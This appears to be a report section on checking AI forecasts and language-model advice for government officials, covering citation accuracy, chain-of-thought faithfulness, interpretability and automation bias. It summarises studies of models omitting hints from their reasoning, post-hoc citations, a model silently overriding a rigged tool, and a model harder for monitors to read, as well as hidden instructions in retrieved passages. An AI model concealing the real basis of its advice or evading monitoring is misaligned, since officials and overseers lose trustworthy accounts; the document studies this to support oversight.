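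Evacuation is safer in this respect because moving people does not change the river. When the office uses barriers, it can avoid the problem by scoring forecasts of the water level upstream and recording what it did after each warning. Police forecasts can have the opposite fault. If police send more officers to a street because of its score, they may make more arrests there, which then seem to confirm the score.

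### Monitoring after deployment

Testing before launch cannot detect later changes, so M-25-21 also requires agencies to monitor high-impact AI. The NHC's yearly review is a good model for this monitoring. The NHC keeps each original forecast, even if an urgent update replaces it hours later, so nobody can improve the record by revising a forecast once the outcome is clear. After the season, it compares the original forecasts with a careful reconstruction of each storm.

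An agency that tracks skill (improvement over a simple baseline) as well as error can tell whether its forecasts got worse or events became harder to predict. In 2025, the National Hurricane Center's errors in forecasting Atlantic storm intensity 60 to 120 hours ahead were 40% to 50% larger than the average of the previous five years. The baseline's errors rose by up to 90%, so skill stayed near its all-time high. The center's two-day intensity error was 13.7 knots, which missed its official target of 10 knots, mainly because so many of the storms intensified rapidly. A manager who looked only at the target might have replaced a system that was working well.

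Floods are too rare to be the flood office's only check on its forecasts. The office took ten years to collect 20 forecasts of 0.70, and it would need roughly that many to notice if such forecasts started coming true only half the time. It should therefore also forecast the river level every evening, which gives 365 checks a year. It can also set alarms for a gauge that stops changing and for rainfall outside the range of the training data. These checks and alarms can reveal a fault before the next flood.

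A new version of the model has no record in live use, so the office can run it alongside the old one for a season, without acting on its forecasts, and compare the two on the same evenings. The office should decide beforehand what result would make it withdraw the model, because it can usually find an excuse for poor results once it has seen them.

Monitoring should cover how officials use forecasts as well as how accurate the forecasts are. PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026) reports that the British, German and Canadian governments use VIEWS forecasts, but that for political reasons the developers rarely learn how. The developers can score the forecasts every month, but only the governments can check whether officials used a sensible threshold for acting on them. To do that, the governments need to keep each forecast with the decision it informed.

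## Explaining a language model's advice

A ministry can score a language model's forecasts, but it can't score the accompanying written assessment in the same way. Suppose the flood office's model writes that the district is likely to flood tonight and that the town should evacuate. The duty official could look at the sources the assessment cites, the reasoning the model wrote before answering, or evidence from inside the model. A good source can show that a claim is true, and written reasoning can show that a conclusion follows from the claims, but neither shows why the model gave the advice. Showing that requires evidence about the model's internal workings or experiments on its behaviour.

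### The standard for human analysts

US intelligence agencies already have rules for written assessments. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, sets them out in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive usually known as ICD 203. The standards date from 2007, and the director approved them again in June 2023, according to *IC Analytic Standards*. The directive doesn't mention AI, but it covers every analytic product, so a model's draft would have to meet the standards before an agency issued it. Four of the nine tradecraft standards matter most for explaining a model's advice.

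| Standard | What the assessment must do | A line that would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Source quality | Identify the sources behind a judgement and describe their age, access, possible bias and risk of deception | "The 4.1-metre reading is from 21:00. This gauge stuck twice last winter." |
| Uncertainty | State how likely the event is, on what basis, and what would change the estimate | "Flooding is likely (0.70). A reading below 3 metres at midnight would lower this." |
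| Assumptions | Keep them apart from evidence and explain what follows if they are wrong | "We assume the upstream dam holds. If it fails, the town has two hours less." |
| Alternatives | Assess other plausible explanations or outcomes | "The gauge may be stuck. Without it, the estimate is 0.30." |

In ICD 203, "likely" means 55% to 80%, "roughly even chance" 45% to 55%, and "unlikely" 20% to 45%. These bands are too wide for some decisions. If the threshold for evacuation is 40%, forecasts of 30% and 44% are both "unlikely" but lead to opposite orders, so the assessment should give the number too. ICD 203 also bars analysts from stating their confidence in a judgement in the same sentence as the likelihood of an event, because readers could confuse the two.

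Most of these rules concern the text itself, so a reader can apply them to a model's draft without knowing how the model works, just as a reader can judge a human analyst's paper without knowing how the analyst's brain works. The source standard also concerns how the judgments were reached, because the sources must be those "upon which judgments are based".

### How a citation gets into the text

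Most systems that cite documents use retrieval, in which software searches a collection and gives the results to the model to write from. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, used a simple version:

1. Split the documents into passages of about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words).
2. Rank the passages by how well their words match the question, and keep the top five. A government system must also leave out anything the user has no right to read.
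3. Give the model the question and the five numbered passages. Tell it to use only those passages, to end every sentence with one citation, and to answer "I don't know" if they are not enough.
4. Let the model write its answer. It generates the citation numbers in the same way as the words around them.

These steps don't guarantee that a citation number refers to the passage that influenced the sentence. The model can cite a passage that doesn't support the claim, or write something it learned in training and cite a passage that looks suitable. A passage can also contain hidden instructions that the model follows.

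Citations are useful because a person can open the source and check whether it exists and supports the sentence that cites it. This check doesn't show whether the source is right or whether the model used it.

### How often the sources support the claims

*DeepResearch Bench* (2025) tested chat models with search tools and "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write a long report. Citation accuracy, the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to, ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). In a report with 50 citations, those rates would leave 11 and three unsupported claims, respectively. A long reference list did not guarantee accuracy. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agent supplied the most usable citations, about 111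 per report, but Perplexity's citations were accurate more often.

DRACO, a 2026 benchmark, used 100 tasks based on what people had asked Perplexity's product to do. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* also reports that the weakest areas were citation quality, where the best system scored only 65%, and factual accuracy, where it scored 68%. The tasks and scoring differ from the 2025 benchmark's, so the lower citation score doesn't mean that citations got worse. Both tests predate the latest models.

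Scores also depend on how much of a statement a citation must support. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) has its judging model count a source as relevant if it supports "some key points" of the statement. For example, suppose the sentence "The river stands at 4.1 metres and will top the wall by midnight" cites the gauge bulletin. The citation would pass because the bulletin supports the river level, but the official needs to know whether the river will top the wall.

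In many deep research systems, one agent searches, another summarises and a third writes, so a claim can become unsupported before the writing starts. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) samples about 200 sentences from each agent in three open-source systems and traces each mistake to the agent that introduced it. An agency could do the same if its contract gave it the intermediate drafts, but not with the finished report alone.

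Even perfectly accurate citations would meet only part of ICD 203's source standard. An accurate citation to a six-hour-old gauge bulletin can still mislead an official who doesn't notice the bulletin's age.

### The reasoning a model writes down

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The "reasoning" shown to officials is often a summary of those steps. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model's internal computation, the raw reasoning text, the summary that a provider may publish in its place, and the explanation in the final answer. A summary can leave out hedging and self-correction that would have warned a reader, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

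Even the raw text can be unfaithful. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways this happens. A model may settle on an answer and then write reasons to fit. It may need the extra computation that writing allows, while the words describe something different. Or the exact wording may carry information that an ordinary reader can't see. Researchers test for the last two by damaging or paraphrasing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

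*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models depended heavily on their written reasoning in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others. Paraphrasing the reasoning gave no sign that its wording carried hidden information. On most tasks, the reasoning of larger, more capable models was less faithful.

### Planting a hint

To find reasons that a model made up afterwards, researchers ask it a question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it:

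faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switched answers

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method of testing models with hints to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that models followed cues such as a supposed expert's suggestion without mentioning them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it affected its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

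Young then tested 12 models with downloadable weights on 498 multiple-choice questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear link to model size. They also varied widely by type of hint.

| What the hint gave as the source of the answer | Reasoning that acknowledged the hint |
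|---|---|
| The model's own answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| An expert's opinion | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

The exact rates are uncertain. DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8% in this study, nearly twice its earlier result, probably because the hints were more explicit and the definition of acknowledgement was broader. A second way of scoring the same responses gave an overall rate of 82.6%. Under both methods, every model failed to acknowledge some influences.

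The hints that models mentioned least are common in government, where a prompt may include the office's previous assessment or a senior adviser's view. ICD 203 warns analysts against undue influence from earlier judgements and against shaping an assessment to suit a policy preference. Both influences may affect a model without appearing in its reasoning.

The final answer shows even less than the reasoning. In a rougher count based on keywords, hints appeared in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, though short answers also leave out many things for brevity. Under either explanation, an official who reads only the answer misses hints that appear in the reasoning.

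Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and argue for it differently each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not completely.

### Newer models can leave more out

Some hints, such as an answer in code, are useless unless the model works something out first. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested eleven models and found that their reasoning stayed informative when they had to do this work in writing. The main results come from one set of science questions, and nobody had told the models to hide anything.

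This protection weakens as models learn to do more without writing it down. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. GPT-6 Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. Most of this evidence comes from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, so it is a poor guide to how often an ordinary assessment leaves out its real basis. But Davies and Bearman note that GPT-6 Astra can also complete many more tasks without written reasoning, and for those tasks there may be no reasoning to review.

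The other leading developers report mixed results. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its models, though less in the more powerful ones. Google DeepMind says Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its earlier models but still legible and informative. According to Davies and Bearman, none of the three companies had published results covering all three kinds of unfaithfulness by October 2026. An agency that wants such results will have to ask for them in the contract.

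### Using an account that may be unfaithful

An explanation can omit some causes and still help people predict what the model will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Other models then predicted the first model's answer to a similar case, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

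gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the increase in accuracy divided by the largest increase possible, so a rise from 80% to 86% is a gain of 0.06 / 0.20 = 30%. The 18 models' explanations of their own answers produced gains of 11% to 37%, and helped more than explanations that other models wrote for the same answers. This suggests that a model has some information about itself that other models lack.

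However, 5% to 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were reversed, it swerved. These were short cases with a few listed facts, so the results may not carry over to a long intelligence assessment.

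Written reasoning is most useful when the reader can check each step. Suppose the flood assessment divides the cost of evacuation by the loss it would prevent to get a threshold of 0.40, then compares the forecast of 0.70 with that threshold. An official can confirm the two amounts and redo the division. If both amounts and the division are correct, the argument for evacuating is sound, even if the model reached its recommendation in some other way.

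Checking the steps in a model's explanation finds false steps but not missing ones. A model swayed by a minister's known preference for evacuation could argue for it in entirely true sentences and leave out the gauge's history of sticking. The best safeguard is ICD 203's requirement to assess alternatives, because the draft must then include the strongest case against its conclusion. The office could also have a second analyst, or a separate run of the model without the minister's view, write that case.

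The checker must also be competent. Li and colleagues gave a jury of three language models some computer code, another model's analysis of its security flaws, and the correct answer. Three models produced 34 wrong analyses between them, and the jury marked only 4 of these as incorrect. In one case, all three jurors accepted a reported flaw that could not occur because the functions involved all stop at the same character. A human expert with the same material agreed much better with the original human labels than the jury did. An agency therefore shouldn't assume that somebody has checked the reasoning just because a second model approved it.

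### Evidence from inside the model

Like GraphCast, a language model holds its intermediate results as long lists of numbers, called activations, and interpretability researchers try to work out what these activations represent. An attribution graph traces which internal features contributed to an answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) uses a well-known example in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph showed a "Texas" feature becoming active before the answer, "Austin". When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

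This is strong evidence because the prediction could have failed. But the researchers first had to train a more readable substitute for the model, and each graph then takes many hours of human work. A long assessment contains hundreds of steps more complicated than this one.

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are easier to use. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. One turns an activation into a short English description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Their score is

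1 − (rebuilding error / error from always guessing the average activation)

so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the average. For three Claude models, the NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

NLAs have helped developers find faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Its NLA descriptions suggested that the model represented these users as native Russian speakers. This led the researchers to training examples that paired a question translated into English with an answer left in its original language.

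But the descriptions contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a specific chronicle that wasn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading descriptions for their themes, giving more weight to claims that recur, and confirming findings by another method.

Šekrst and Geld object to the training target because a description can be good enough to rebuild an activation without being a true account of what the activation does. NLA results partly support them, because deleting false but related claims made the rebuilding worse, which means false claims can help the score. However, editing a description sometimes changed the model's behaviour as expected. Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in one description altered the end of a rhyme about half the time. This shows that the description captured something that affects the output, but not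 that the description was correct.

An official most wants to know whether the advice would have been different if some fact had changed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested how well a predictor could judge whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour, either from the transcript alone or with help from one of three tools that read activations. None of the tools improved the predictions, even after Claude Fable 5 spent a night optimising how to use them. The text from one tool, the NLA, explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour. The same kinds of tools did help auditors investigate models that researchers had deliberately given a narrow fault.

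Other attempts to trace the effect of a hint have had similar trouble. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, used natural language autoencoders (NLAs) on a small model to tell whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They improved NLAs in several other ways, including by reducing false claims, but none of their changes improved results on this test. The activations may hold little information about what the model would have done otherwise. Li and colleagues tried seven internal analyses of how an appeal to authority changed models' answers, and none isolated a compact mechanism, though their methods may have missed one.

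No current method explains a particular assessment reliably enough for an official to depend on it. Interpretability is useful when a developer audits a model before release and has time to confirm each lead. A government buyer could ask for the audit results.

### The right answer and an unused source

Suppose the flood assessment recommends evacuation and cites the gauge bulletin and an engineer's report on the flood wall. Both documents are real and support the recommendation, and the town floods that night. But the model based its recommendation on a line in the prompt noting that the mayor wanted to evacuate, and added the sources afterwards.

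In a test of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked the model to solve a sum with a code tool that they had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model gave the correct answer, 491, and didn't mention the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested that it had used an answer it worked out before running the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. A user would have thought that the tool had confirmed the result.

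In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) called this behaviour post-rationalisation and reported that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test with better controls. They took four words from a sentence the model had written, added them to a retrieved passage that the model hadn't cited for that sentence, and ran the question again. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the change, it cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon instead, although the article was still there.

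Citations moved to the altered passage in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9% on a set based on web pages. Three versions of the model trained to search, with rewards for correct answers, did no better. The study would probably have detected a change of at least seven percentage points, so a large improvement is unlikely. The model was small by current standards. The test is also indirect. It shows that some citations follow matching words, which makes them poor evidence of what the model used, but it can't identify which original citations were unfaithful.

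In the flood example, a citation check would find nothing wrong. The stated reasoning might be sound at every step and never include the mayor's opinion, since an authority's opinion is among the influences that appear least often in models' stated reasoning. The mayor might appear in an NLA's output, but the office couldn't tell whether the mayor's opinion had affected the advice or was only a passing association.

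The office would learn more from an experiment. Staff could remove the line about the mayor and run the model several times, then restore the line, change the gauge reading from 4.1 metres to 2 metres, and repeat the runs. If the advice changes in the first test but not in the second, the mayor's view mattered more than the gauge reading. Staff should also try removing both, because if either one is enough to support evacuation, removing only the other will not change the advice.

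The official can still justify the evacuation that night if they read the bulletin and the report and found them sufficient, because those reasons don't depend on the model. But the draft fails ICD 203's source standard, because its judgement wasn't based on the sources it names. The same model might recommend evacuation on a dry evening if the mayor wanted it, and an auditor who believed the citations would look for the fault in the gauge. The official should therefore record the two documents as the reasons for the order, and separately record that the model's advice depended on the mayor's view.

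## Whether explanations improve officials' decisions

Few officials have time to check every source behind a model's advice, so agencies hope that explanations will show them which recommendations to doubt. The usual argument has three steps:

1. An explanation lets the official see when the advice is wrong.
2. The official then departs from it.
3. Decisions therefore improve.

Explanations can fail to improve officials' decisions. A fluent explanation can make wrong advice look right. An official may notice a fault but follow the advice anyway because overruling it requires a supervisor's approval. An official who learns to doubt the system may also start to reject good advice.

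Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead officials to act on wrong advice (an error of commission), such as evacuating a town because a stuck gauge triggered a flood warning, or to miss a problem the system didn't flag (an error of omission), such as never checking the river because the software raised no alarm. Explaining the advice can help only with errors of commission, because when the system raises no alarm, there is no advice to explain. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads to under-reliance, in which people reject a system's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than their own judgement.

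### Seeing that the advice is wrong

In most of the early experiments that seemed to show explanations helped, the AI was much more accurate than the participants, so anything that made people agree with it would have raised their scores. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) removed this advantage by choosing questions that people and the AI answered about equally well. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test.

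In the beer task, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence reached 89%. Those who also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI reached 88%, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations brought no significant benefit in the other two tasks either. Even highlights chosen by a human expert did not significantly improve the results, so bad highlights were not the whole problem.

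Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. In the beer and logic tasks, people who saw explanations did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. In the book review task, however, explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could have spotted these mistakes unaided, and that seeing a few obvious ones taught them to be careful. Explanations may therefore reveal errors mainly to readers who already know enough to recognise them.

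The experiment also tested showing people the best evidence for the AI's second most likely answer, much as ICD 203 requires analysts to assess alternatives. When the AI was unsure, people who saw evidence for both answers agreed with it less often, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) with 199 people who answered questions about the nutrients in meals. Some had to commit to an answer first, some had to wait for the AI's advice, and others saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance on the AI compared with ordinary explanations, but people disliked the most effective ones. An agency that chooses software by staff preference might therefore reject the design that best reduces over-reliance.

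### Real officials with wrong scores

Online volunteers judging beer reviews have little at stake and no other information to consult, unlike the call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide whether a report of child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave screeners a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20. A technical fault then created conditions that nobody could ethically have set up as an experiment on real children. It fed the tool some wrong inputs, often a zero where the family had a record, so screeners sometimes saw a score that was too low or too high.

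*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that screeners saw with the scores that the tool should have shown, using 11,802 reports from 2015 to 2017. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners sent almost 60% of those with a falsely low score for investigation, compared with about 30% of the others. Among the families they then visited, social workers offered services to more than half of the first group but only 15% of the second. The screeners had identified many of the families who needed help without any indication on the screen.

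Screeners were less good at catching scores that were too high. The tool marked the most serious cases as mandatory investigations, which a screener could drop only with a supervisor's approval. Screeners investigated 66% of all cases marked this way, and 57% of those marked only because of the fault. For lower scores, there was no such clear sign that screeners noticed overestimates.

The tool did not explain its scores, so these results support the second step of the argument but not the first. De-Arteaga and colleagues credit the results to the screeners having heard the call, being able to open the original records, and having learned the job before the tool existed. An explanation might have exposed the fault by displaying a zero that a screener knew to be wrong, but it might also have discouraged screeners from opening the records.

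The study counted a score as wrong if it differed from what the tool should have calculated, but the correctly calculated score may also misjudge the family, and many of the errors were small. Decisions seemed to improve overall. The share of investigations that led to services or concerned a family with an open case rose from 37% before the tool was introduced to 44% afterward, although a before-and-after comparison cannot prove that the tool caused the increase.

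Judges have used risk scores less consistently. The studies that De-Arteaga and colleagues review found that the scores reduced the number of people in jail before trial much less than courts expected, or not at all, largely because judges varied widely in how often they followed them. In Kentucky, the racial gap in detention grew after judges received the scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the scores more often, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. In Maryland, where human errors made some sentencing recommendations wrong, judges tended to discount those that were too harsh but follow those that were too lenient for violent offences.

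The Kentucky result is a reason not to count overrides as evidence of good oversight. Judges who often override the software could be making their decisions less fair.

### Experiments with soldiers and cadets

Since 2025 several experiments have tested military personnel, who had been much debated but little studied. *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026) describes two experiments using a replica of an AI targeting tool. The 2,015 participants were Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage.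 This difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The experiments found no evidence of automation bias.

This is evidence against the common fear that soldiers will approve whatever a computer recommends, though Shereshevsky stresses that it is a single study with clear limitations. It is weaker evidence that explanations improve decisions. People reportedly became more willing to approve strikes recommended by software, which is an improvement if the strikes were justified and people had previously relied on the software too little, but over-reliance if the targets were wrong. Bansal's participants also accepted more advice when it came with an explanation, including advice that was wrong.

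Two other studies did vary whether the advice was right. The first, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), reports a 2022 survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. After AI advice, the chance of switching was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. A short course that makes staff familiar with AI but not with its faults could therefore increase their reliance on it. However, switching doesn't always indicate over-reliance, because some of the people who switched were correcting a mistake.

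*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of all trials, including those with good advice, and the public did so in 9.0%. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of switching to its answer was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as AI background.

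Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference between the cadets and the public, but they cannot prove it. The cadets took the test three years after the public did and were better at the task, with 77% correct in practice rounds compared with 52% for the public. The statistical analysis adjusts for practice scores but not for the difference in dates.

The study also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44% of trials, about the same as the public. This figure is probably too high because it seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. It is based on 516 trials, which is about the total number of easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice.

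The cadets switched more often when the description said the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than when it said testing was still under way (4.6%), while the public barely distinguished between the two. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser would be sensible in real work, but it could not help in the experiment because the advice was right or wrong at random, whatever the description.

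In an Australian experiment reported in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 officer cadets each watch 12 short films and decide whether to shoot the person who appeared. Some films carried labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels significantly affected the cadets' choices, but the object the person was holding had a large effect. In one set of films, cadets made the right choice less often when the person held a camera than when the person held a rifle.

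The study had only 81 participants, so it could have missed a sizeable effect. The researchers had also warned the cadets that labels might be wrong, and the cadets could see the person for themselves. An analyst looking at a stranger's risk score cannot see the person and might depend on the software much more.

### Whether decisions improve

The third step needs more than a fall in over-reliance, because officials may also reject more good advice. If a tool is right nine times in ten, rejecting good advice one percentage point more often spoils as many decisions as following bad advice nine percentage points less often saves. The more accurate the tool is, the better officials must be at recognizing bad advice for their decisions to improve overall.

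A review of many experiments can show how people and AI usually perform together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. They measured differences in Hedges' g, which is roughly

(average score of one group − average score of the other) / standard deviation of the scores

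People working with AI did better than people alone (effect size g = 0.64), but worse than people or AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23). If scores typically varied by 10 points, the second effect would be a loss of about 2.3 points. Explanations made no significant difference.

The result depended on whether the person or the AI was better to begin with. In one set of experiments, people identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but people using the AI reached only 69%. In the same setup with pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and both together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This fits Allegheny, where the screeners had experience and information of their own.

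Those experiments mostly predate today's language models. The same researchers now run an automated review in which AI agents find and read new studies of generative AI. Its October 2026 results (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*) cover 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. As in the earlier experiments, people working with AI did better on average than people alone (g = 0.53), but still worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 comparisons tested the AI alone.

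In a change from the earlier finding, people in the newer studies gained more from AI when it gave an explanation (p = 0.002). This analysis was exploratory, and studies with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. The gain is also measured against people working alone, so if the AI is usually better than they are, an explanation that simply persuades them to agree will produce a gain. Bansal's experiment was designed to avoid this flaw.

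Dividing the work between the official and the model was associated with better results on both measures. In the flood office, the model could estimate the probability while the official checks the roads and the hospital, which the model has no data on. That may be a better use of the official's ten minutes than reading an explanation of the model's 0.70 estimate.

### What officials can check in minutes

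Time pressure tends to increase over-reliance, according to earlier research that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite. In the nine-country survey, people were also more likely to switch in the harder rounds. Those rounds both limited time to a few seconds and hid parts of the aircraft, so the effect of time can't be separated from the effect of the hidden parts.

Stress can also lead people to reject correct information from a machine. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues call this a case of algorithm aversion because the crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian. In 2003 two accidents involving the US Patriot missile system killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn report that an automated aid made an error and that established practice was to accept the automated settings. A rule that crews always trust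 the machine, or always doubt it, would have prevented either the *Vincennes* shootdown or the Patriot accidents, but not both.

An office should first work out how much time it has to check a forecast. If a river will top the wall at 06:00 and evacuation takes five hours, the order must go out by 01:00. An official who receives the forecast at 22:30 has two and a half hours to check it, however urgent the screen looks, while one who receives it at 00:50 has ten minutes.

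In ten minutes, an official can check when the gauge last changed, run the model without it, call someone who can see the river, and ask the police whether the bridge is open. This works only if the office has already built a way to rerun the model and knows whom to call. Ten minutes is too short to find out whether the model is calibrated or its explanations are faithful, so someone must have settled those questions before the storm. The office should also decide in advance what to do if the checks are unfinished at 01:00, because otherwise the official's delay amounts to a decision to stay.

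The telephone call is worth more than a longer explanation because it brings in evidence that the model did not use.

### The false alarm of 1983

Nuclear early warning is the hardest case because an attack may leave leaders only minutes to respond, and a mistaken response cannot be undone. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American missile, then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike would have used far more than five missiles, that the warning system was new, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Investigators concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches.

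A faithful explanation might have made Petrov's task harder. It would have pointed to bright signals that the satellites really had recorded above an American missile base. His reasons for doubt came from strategy, the system's short record and a separate sensor, all outside the satellites' calculation.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the separate sensor matters. Suppose the chance of an attack on any night is one in a million, and the satellites never miss a real attack but give a false alarm one night in 1,000. In a billion nights there would be about 1,000 attacks and a million false alarms, so the chance that any one alarm is real is about 0.1%. If radar is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the satellites' errors, both systems will give a false alarm together on only about 1,000 nights. An alarm from both would then have about a 50% chance of being real.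 If the second source were instead another screen showing the same satellite data, or a confident AI summary of that data, the chance would still be about 0.1%.

AI could still help with the checks. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes proposals to compare a suspected launch's infrared signal with those of known missiles and to look for sensor readings that suggest a fault. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to rule out false missile tracks. Agahi warns that AI may detect a launch correctly but lack the political and military context to judge whether it is a real threat. Petrov supplied some of that context himself, but an operator who has spent years with a system that is almost always right may be less ready to do so. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found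 more automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

Petrov's decision is a single case, remembered because it ended well, so it does not show how often officers in his position would be right to overrule an alarm. Real attacks are too rare to calculate that rate from, so exercises are the only way to estimate it.

### Testing the tool and its users together

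A supplier's accuracy figures describe only the software, and the supplier may not know what officials use it for. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) reports that an AI company official's chief worry in March 2026 was that the company had not validated its model for compiling military target lists. The agency therefore has to do its own testing, with the officials who will use the tool.

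The flood office could replay past storms in a simulator and randomly assign its officials to three groups. One would work without AI, one would see the AI's forecast and recommendation, and one would also see the explanation. The office would need the first group to tell whether the tool helps at all, and the second because it might otherwise credit the explanation with an improvement that came from the forecast. It should also run the software alone on the same cases. A fourth group could make a provisional decision before seeing the advice.

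Some of the advice must be deliberately wrong. The planted errors should resemble real ones, such as a stuck gauge or an outdated evacuation cost, and officials should be able to find them by checking the records or making a phone call. Some cases should test for errors of omission, which the West Point experiment could not measure. In these cases, the river rises but the software gives no warning.

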